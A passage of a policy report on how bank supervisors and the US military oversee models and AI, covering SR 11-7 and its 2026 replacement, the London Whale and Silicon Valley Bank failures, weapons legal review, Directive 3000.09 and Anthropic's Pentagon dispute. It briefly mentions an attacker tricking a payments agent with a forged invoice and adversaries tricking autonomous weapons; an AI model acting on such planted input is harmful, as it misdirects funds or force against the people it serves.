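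Somebody then has to act on that finding. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Even a competent validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus rises with the number of loans, and has no influence if the head of lending can ignore their reports.

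Once the formula is in use, the bank compares its predictions with results. Suppose the formula gave 10,000 borrowers an average default probability of 3 percent, so the bank expected about 300 defaults, but 420 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35. Defaults aren't fully independent, since one factory closure can affect hundreds of borrowers, but a gap of 120 still needs an explanation. The bank might raise each estimate by 40 percent. An applicant's estimate of 5 percent would then become 7 percent, and a bank with a cut-off of 6 percent would turn that person down.

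SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year. The board of directors and senior management were to set the bank-wide approach, and the board was to receive regular reports on significant model risk.

Examiners usually ask for the bank's inventory of models, pick some, read their validation reports and check whether the bank fixed the problems its validators found. They rarely rebuild a model themselves. If they find a serious gap, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that requires the bank to correct the problem. If the bank doesn't correct it, supervisors can lower its confidential rating, restrict its business or fine it.

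Little of this shows whether the formula discriminates. A credit score can predict defaults accurately and still break fair-lending law, which examiners check separately.

### What changed on 17 April 2026

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text with its Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but loosens much of the detail.

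| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories | Only complex methods of this kind; simple spreadsheet arithmetic is out |
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes under the Fed and OCC; from 2017, FDIC banks with $1 billion or more | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
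| Validators | Generally independent of developers and users | Rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
| Board of directors | Sets the approach with senior management | Absent from the section on governance |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Out of scope |

Agentic AI systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text or predictions. The new guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it still applies to the hypothetical bank's credit score, even if analysts rebuild the score with machine learning. It does not cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. A footnote leaves each bank to determine the controls for such tools through its own risk management practices.

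The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance, but fair-lending law did not change.

Failure to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to both documents. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because SR 11-7 was never legally binding either, and the agencies adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act when poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But the examiner now has to make that case, and a bank's failure to review a model for two years, for example, is no longer enough on its own.

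The agencies say they left out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to Traders Union's *OCC outlines bank regulatory overhaul and innovation push in U.S. banking*, the OCC has also described the revision as a way to avoid unnecessarily hindering banks' use of AI. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, partly agrees, arguing that SR 11-7 suited older statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, so examiners will keep asking about these systems while banks have less idea what a good answer looks like. The piece adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule in substance.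 Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks while regulators wait.

The critics are mostly right. The agencies could have kept the parts of the 2011 guidance about listing AI systems, naming an owner for each and deciding who may switch one off, because a bank can do these things however fast the technology changes. But some of the 2011 tests fit language models badly. Predicted defaults are easy to compare with actual ones, whereas a summary of a customer's complaint has no single correct version to compare it with.

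In April the OCC said that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned. There was no sign of it by early December.

### Questions, a state guide and an OCC framework

Bank examiners have an advantage in overseeing AI because they already meet banks regularly. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can manage with the tools they already have for checking that these systems operate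 safely.

The weakness is that two examiners may ask different questions. State regulators were the first to address this. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released a guide that gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The guide covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026) and also applies to state-licensed firms that are not banks, according to the CSBS announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

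State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, but most of these are small. CSBS's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,472 such banks, with 33 percent of the industry's assets. The guide therefore covers most banks but not most of the industry's assets, which are largely in national banks supervised by the OCC.

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for its examiners. Following Executive Order 14434, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It has sixteen components, including privacy and internal audit. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed and approved it.

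Its central idea is to judge a system by the damage it could do, not by how advanced it is. A crude agent that can start transactions may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. At the invented bank, a language model that writes first drafts of rejection letters would need fairly light checks, but much heavier ones if it could approve loans and pay out the money.

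The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the volume of work among the factors in choosing between them. This is sensible because high volume can leave a human in the loop with very little time to review each action. If an agent processes 2,000 loan applications in an eight-hour day and one employee has to approve them all, the employee has about 14 seconds for each.

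Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. A good argument for this is that a bad loan costs the bank the same whether a person or a model approved it, and the credit department already knows how to deal with bad loans. A separate AI department might know less about lending and give other departments an excuse to stop checking for problems.

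The combined risk can go unnoticed when several departments rely on the same AI model. Suppose a bank uses one vendor's model to screen loans, spot fraud and answer customers. A faulty update could damage all three at once, while each department records only a modest problem. SR 26-2 recommends that banks assess their models together as well as individually, because several may share data or assumptions. But it doesn't apply to generative AI, and the OCC's framework, which mostly does, disclaims any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The framework does suggest that examiners trace how a failure might spread from one category to another, which could lead an alert examiner to the shared model.

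The framework also creates no expectations for banks, not even that they use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Schroeder observes that banks typically comply closely with such documents anyway, because they know examiners will use them.

Others want either lighter or stricter oversight. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

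### The London Whale: warnings that nobody followed up

Examiners' findings are confidential, so it is hard to test whether this supervision catches AI failures. Two older failures, neither involving modern AI, have a much fuller public record.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A trader in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The office measured its risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst days.

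In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was over its risk limit. The bank then approved a new value-at-risk model, which cut the reported figure roughly in half. JPMorgan initially reported that the office's value-at-risk averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the earlier model and raised the figure to $129 million.

The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that employees had run the new model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, one of which contained a mistake. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110:

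- Intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5 percent
- Actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8 percent

The sum is always twice the average, so the mistake halved every movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. Other factors also lowered the reported risk. An independent validator who recalculated a few rows would have found the mistake.

SR 11-7 had been in force for nearly ten months, and JPMorgan had a model review group, as the guidance recommended. The group knew about the manual spreadsheets but approved the model after limited testing, while the investment office pressed for a decision. The bank formally had independent validation, but the reviewers did not challenge the model effectively.

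The supervisors did little better. They missed the problem despite having enough warning to look for it. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the OCC had received reports of the office's limit breaches and had not followed up on them, although the bank had also withheld some information. The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned examinations of the office in earlier years but never carried them out.

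The 2026 guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but it would probably still cover a value-at-risk model, because the model as a whole rests on statistical theory. The guidance also accepts that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls. This is more worrying, because a trading desk that has broken its limits will think its need is urgent.

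### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without enough force

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day.

A model had made the danger harder to see. Banks estimate how long depositors will leave their money in place, because stable deposits offset some of the risk of holding long-term bonds. Suppose a one-point rise in interest rates reduces the value of a bank's bonds by $6 for every $100. If the bank assumes its deposits are fairly stable, its model may show a $3 gain on the deposit side and a net loss of $3. If the bank assumes they are very stable, the model may show a $5 gain and a net loss of only $1, even though the bonds and the depositors are the same.

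Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. In a 2023 review, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that the new assumption was poorly supported and made the risk appear smaller without reducing it.

In late 2021, Fed supervisors issued six findings on how the bank managed its cash needs. In May 2022 they issued three more on its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its management rating. They raised the issue of interest-rate risk with the bank's executives in October and issued a finding on it in November. They were preparing a further downgrade when the bank collapsed. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

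Barr's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they did find. Both conclusions have some truth, but the second failure seems more serious here because supervisors had issued nine findings in about six months, so better detection was not their main need. Barr also reported that staff had felt pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

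This makes another change in 2026 matter more for AI. On 27 August the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule on examinations and supervisory findings. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) describes the rule as reshaping supervision around material financial risk. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

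Defenders of the new approach can cite Silicon Valley Bank too. Few of the bank's 31 supervisory findings directly concerned interest rates, and a bank with that many problems to fix may put off the most important one. Fewer, weightier findings might have worked better. But narrowing the list helps only if examiners can tell early which problems will become material, and the risk from an AI agent may look immaterial until the agent makes a costly mistake.

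Both cases show that supervisors can have the relevant information for months and still fail to stop the loss. They can't tell us how often supervisors catch flawed models, because both became public by ending in disaster, while a model that an examiner privately forced a bank to fix would leave no public trace.

### A named manager in the UK

JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties to US and British authorities in September 2013, money that in effect came from its shareholders. US regulators can fine or ban individuals, but neither SR 11-7 nor its successor requires a bank to name in advance one executive who answers for its models. The OCC's framework includes identifying accountable executives only as something a bank "may" do.

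The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, goes further. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management. The statement's definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model fits it much more easily than it fits the American definition.

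Under a separate law, the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise the named manager if the bank breaks the rules in the manager's area of responsibility and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly when it moved customers to a new computer system in 2018. Many customers lost access to their accounts after the move.

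The TSB case also shows the limits of the British rule. The fine came five years after the failure and was small beside the £48.65 million that regulators had already fined the bank. A manager who took reasonable steps would owe nothing, however much harm a model did. Still, the British rule comes closer than the American guidance to giving one person the duty, the power and a reason to care, provided the bank actually lets its named manager stop a profitable model. Banks in the euro area face a further complication because the European Central Bank's supervision overlaps with that of the EU's AI authorities.

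### Who can examine an AI agent?

Bank supervisors have more quantitative expertise than most regulators. The OCC employs economists who help examiners assess banks' models, and it listed its chief economist as the contact for the April guidance. Those skills transfer well to assessing a machine-learning credit score, but less well to assessing an agent with access to the payments system, because the examiner also has to understand software permissions and how an attacker might trick the agent with a forged invoice.

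Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the council through which federal and state supervisors coordinate has told Congress it offered examiners several opportunities for AI training. The availability of training doesn't establish how many examiners can test a language model. None of the federal agencies appears to publish that number, so outsiders can't compare it with the workload.

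The OCC has had trouble recruiting technology staff before. In testimony summarised by Citizen Portal, an OCC official cited the hiring of a fraudulent chief financial technology officer and an email breach that the agency took nearly two years to find and stop. The official said the agency was working to recruit qualified staff.

Overall supervisory staffing at the Fed, however, has been falling. Barr's review found that the Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. In October 2025 Bowman told employees that the supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most of the Fed's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so they fell outside this cut. But the Washington division sets policy for them and oversees their work, and it planned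 to do so with about 150 fewer people just as banks were giving AI agents permission to act.

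## Armed forces: legal review and command responsibility for AI weapons

Unlike the FDA and the bank supervisors, which oversee AI that other organisations build and use, a defence department mostly oversees itself. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys AI weapons, trains people to use them, decides whether they are lawful, and investigates when they kill the wrong people. It does this through two institutions much older than AI: legal review of new weapons, and a chain of command in which officers answer for what their units do.

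### What a weapons lawyer asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the procedure to each government, creates no body to check the results, and doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The United States never joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute essay by two US Army officers, describes the current process. Pentagon policy requires an authorised attorney to conduct a legal review of every new or modified weapon. In the Army, the National Security Law Division conducts these reviews on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the service's most senior uniformed lawyer.

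The reviewer asks whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category, such as blinding lasers. Few weapons fail this review. A rifle passes because a soldier can aim it at an enemy, even though a soldier could also aim it at a child. The balloon bombs that Japan released to drift across the Pacific in the Second World War would fail because nobody could aim them. The reviewer can also recommend training or limits on how troops use the weapon.

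Most of the law of war applies later, at each attack. The commander has to distinguish fighters from civilians and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave those judgments to the person holding it. If a weapon picks its own targets, part of the judgment happens in software written months earlier. The lawyer then needs to know how often the software is wrong and in what surroundings, and can learn this only from test data.

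### Tyres on tanks

The Lieber Institute essay describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks. The weapon needs a software update, perhaps within hours. Under Army rules, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the central office has to write a new one.

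It is hard to say whether the tyre update crosses that line. The weapon is still intended to destroy tanks, but its effects depend on what else the new software mistakes for a tank. Suppose the old version misidentified 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles and the new version misidentifies 5 in 1,000. If the weapon examines 2,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistakes rises from 2 to 10. A lawyer would want to know that, but the unit can't find it out quickly. Even if soldiers tested the update on 300 pictures of civilian vehicles and saw no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent, or 20 mistakes in 2,000 vehicles.

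The two officers argue that a single central office cannot keep up with this pace of change, citing Ukraine, where each side continually adapts to the other's innovations. They suggest letting lawyers in the field write preliminary reviews, letting regional commands approve modifications to systems that headquarters has already reviewed, and setting up a faster central board. They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly.

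The speed problem is real. Regional approval seems the best of the proposed options because headquarters would still examine the original weapon. A brigade's own lawyer is in a weaker position, with no laboratory to test the update and a commander who wants it tonight. The Army might also adopt something like the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, with headquarters agreeing in advance which kinds of retraining a unit may do without a new review.

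### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons are also subject to a separate policy review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override.

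A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. A drone sent to destroy six tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone is autonomous if it searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds.

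Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them for operational use.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
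| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and controls allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | The design limits their likelihood and harm | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

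A working group prepares the cases. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It can also tell a military service whether a planned weapon needs senior review. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision in 2023, said the group would "put the paper package together" and senior leaders would decide, according to Breaking Defense.

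Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review but still need ordinary testing and legal review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, and weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Non-lethal tools that disable equipment without physical force, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon if there is an urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver.

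The directive also doesn't cover software that isn't itself a weapon, which matters more as AI spreads through military planning. If a program recommends a target and an analyst approves it, a human has selected the target, so the missile fired at it counts as semi-autonomous at most. Like the bank employee approving an AI agent's loan decisions, the analyst may have very little time for each decision, and senior reviewers never check whether that time is enough.

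A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The tyre update changes the algorithm in response to a new countermeasure, so it is more likely to trigger this review than the Army's legal review. But "substantially" is vague enough that a unit in a hurry could decide a change doesn't qualify and skip the senior review.

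Even without a new review, later software changes must be appropriately tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, decides much of how that testing is done, so the safeguard's effectiveness depends on the office's capacity.

### No human in the loop required

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that US policy neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, although news reports often claim otherwise. Under the policy directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they can do by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon, without controlling it afterwards. A commander could comply by sending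 an approved weapon to hunt tanks in a valley for an hour with nobody watching. Horowitz likewise said in 2023 that the directive didn't prohibit any particular weapon.

A flexible standard is useful partly because an officer on a ship under attack from twenty missiles may not have time to approve each interception. The US government has also argued since 2018 that automated targeting can spare civilians by hitting military objectives more accurately. But officials have never clearly defined "appropriate", and an investigator would struggle to show that an officer fell short of a standard that varies with the weapon, the place and the kind of war.

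### A rewrite and a bill, both unfinished

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* presents the memorandum as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping commanders and agency heads accountable.

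Annual review is a good idea for a policy that went more than ten years between its first version and its 2023 revision. The 90-day limit is harder to defend. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that a host country might respond to such an incident by closing its bases to US forces, which would give enemies a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing one.

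The definitions are also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them instead of overhauling them. One Senate bill, published on govinfo, would cover any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The directive's wording is "select and engage". Replacing "and" with "or" would cover many more weapons, including those that find targets by themselves but wait for a person before firing.

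The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. By law the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a new version before the public does.

Congress is writing its own rules into the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and specify what human judgment involves: operators able to supervise and stop a system, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and records of how the software chose its targets. It would also require the military to keep a repository of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding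 to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

Senator Mark Kelly was among those who pressed for the draft defense bill's language on "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A House Armed Services subcommittee text has sections on reporting AI incidents and updating the policy on autonomous systems.

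None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a final text might appear within days. Congress could still change or drop the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.

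### New offices for using autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has been creating bodies for autonomous systems much faster than it has been rewriting the rules for those systems. It already had a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had then ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the top of the department. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

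*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. Such a command needs legislation, although the memo suggests Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

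These purpose-built bodies exist to get weapons to troops, not to oversee those weapons. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, one Senate defence bill would also make the head of a robotics command the main authority for operational tests of autonomous systems. The officer under pressure to field a drone would then help decide whether it works. The services already test much of their own equipment, so this would not be a complete break with practice, but it would make the independent test office more important.

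A committee that Congress created in the 2026 defence act comes closer to oversight. LawAI, a legal research group, describes it as a forum where senior Pentagon officials will set policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

### When nobody meant to do harm

Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law. Commanders are guilty if forces under their effective control committed war crimes, they knew or should have known about the crimes, and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A US military commission used an early version of the rule in 1945 to convict General Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Officers also use the phrase more loosely, to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does and can lose the job without having committed a crime.

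Critics of autonomous weapons think the criminal rule of command responsibility fails when a machine does the killing. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, that a machine can't commit a war crime because it has no intentions, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. The commander may also have been unable to foresee what the software would do. Suing the manufacturer is unlikely to work either, because US law often protects contractors that built a weapon to the government's specifications.

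The usual view is that a commander who releases an autonomous weapon is carrying out an attack, not supervising someone else's. If a commander knows that a drone confuses tractors with tanks and sends it over farmland at harvest time, a prosecutor could charge the commander with an indiscriminate attack without relying on the doctrine of command responsibility. If the commander only ignored a warning that nobody had tested the latest update, a US military prosecutor could charge dereliction of duty, a lesser offence that covers negligence.

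If the drone passed its tests and the commander followed the training, but it still killed a family in a tractor, probably nobody has committed a crime. The critics are right that a gap exists here, but it is older than AI. In October 2015 an American gunship crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, because it judged the attack unintentional. The Pentagon punished no one for a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in August 2021.

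AI is likely to widen the gap because more mistakes will come from software that commanders can't inspect, so more deaths will count as unforeseeable. The department has some control over what its commanders can foresee. If no one has to measure a weapon's error rate and pass it on, a commander can truthfully claim not to have known it. Mandatory testing and the targeting records in the Senate draft would narrow the gap, because investigators could compare what the software did with what the commander had learned about it beforehand.

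Another answer is to make the state pay. International law already holds a state responsible for violations by its armed forces. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should owe compensation for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is to blame. That would help victims more than a failed prosecution would, although officers would face no penalty.

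The people who approve a weapon have the least at stake. The lawyers and the three senior officials must check it and can stop it, but the directive sets no penalty for approving one they should have rejected. If the weapon later kills someone by mistake, they may well have moved to other jobs by then.

### What the public can see of failures

Nobody outside the government can tell how often these reviews identify a dangerous weapon. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary must report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, but there is no public count of reviews or refusals.

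An older and much better documented failure occurred during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry also found problems with the jet's identification equipment and with the battery's training and rules. Ten days later, another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot.

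The Tornado case is a reason not to rely on a human in the loop, because one was present. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It added that identification failures had turned up in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also found problems long before the bank collapsed and didn't get them corrected.

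Directive 3000.09 would probably exempt a Patriot battery from senior review today, as either a semi-autonomous weapon or a supervised defensive one. Decades of experience with such systems are a fair reason for the exemption. But a new defensive weapon that uses AI could qualify for the same exemption without any such history.

The repository in the Senate draft would at least give investigators records to count. It would be more useful if someone outside the programme also looked for failures, because a unit has little reason to record a near miss that makes its own weapon look unreliable.

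### Lawyers, testers and civilian-harm staff

All of these safeguards need people, and since early 2025 the Pentagon has weakened several of the offices that supply them.

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The Army issues its weapons reviews on behalf of its top uniformed lawyer, the Judge Advocate General. A federal statute forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the Judge Advocate General's independent advice, but it did not prevent the dismissal. No public evidence shows that a reviewer has changed an opinion as a result, though a lawyer deciding whether to object to a popular weapon would know about the dismissals. In September 2025 Hegseth also approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

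The independent test office lost about half its staff after Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to shrink from 94 people to 46 and stop using contractors. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, while the Senate draft would give the office a central part in checking autonomous weapons. Congress might restore the money. If it doesn't, the office will have far fewer people to study test results and decide how much retesting each software change needs.

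The third group works on civilian harm. In 2022 the Pentagon began hiring specialists to help commanders avoid civilian deaths and learn from strikes that went wrong, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. News organisations reported in March 2025 that the department was moving to close the programme. These specialists could have given the military a second, partly independent way to find failures, because they would examine reports of civilian deaths that a weapon's logs might record as successful hits. In his June 2026 letter, Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any dedicated civilian-harm staff.

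The Pentagon also seems short of expertise in AI itself. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that Government Accountability Office auditors found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. The main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

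### A supplier's terms as a limit

For a while, the strictest limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude, a leading AI model, came from its developer, Anthropic. The company signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The first condition was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after review. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

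The government's best argument that it should decide is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a software company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't change a model during an operation. On Anthropic's side, the maker of a model usually knows most about how it fails, and companies are ordinarily free to turn down work they think is dangerous.

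Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

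Even a win for Anthropic would be unlikely to restore the limit. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). NSPM-11 also directs agencies to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off a model mid-mission, but it also means a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw needs the customer's permission to fix it.

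A supplier can use a contract to restrain a customer only while the customer needs that supplier. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House. Much of those agreements is not public, so outsiders can't tell how many of the eight companies asked for limits of their own.

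## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

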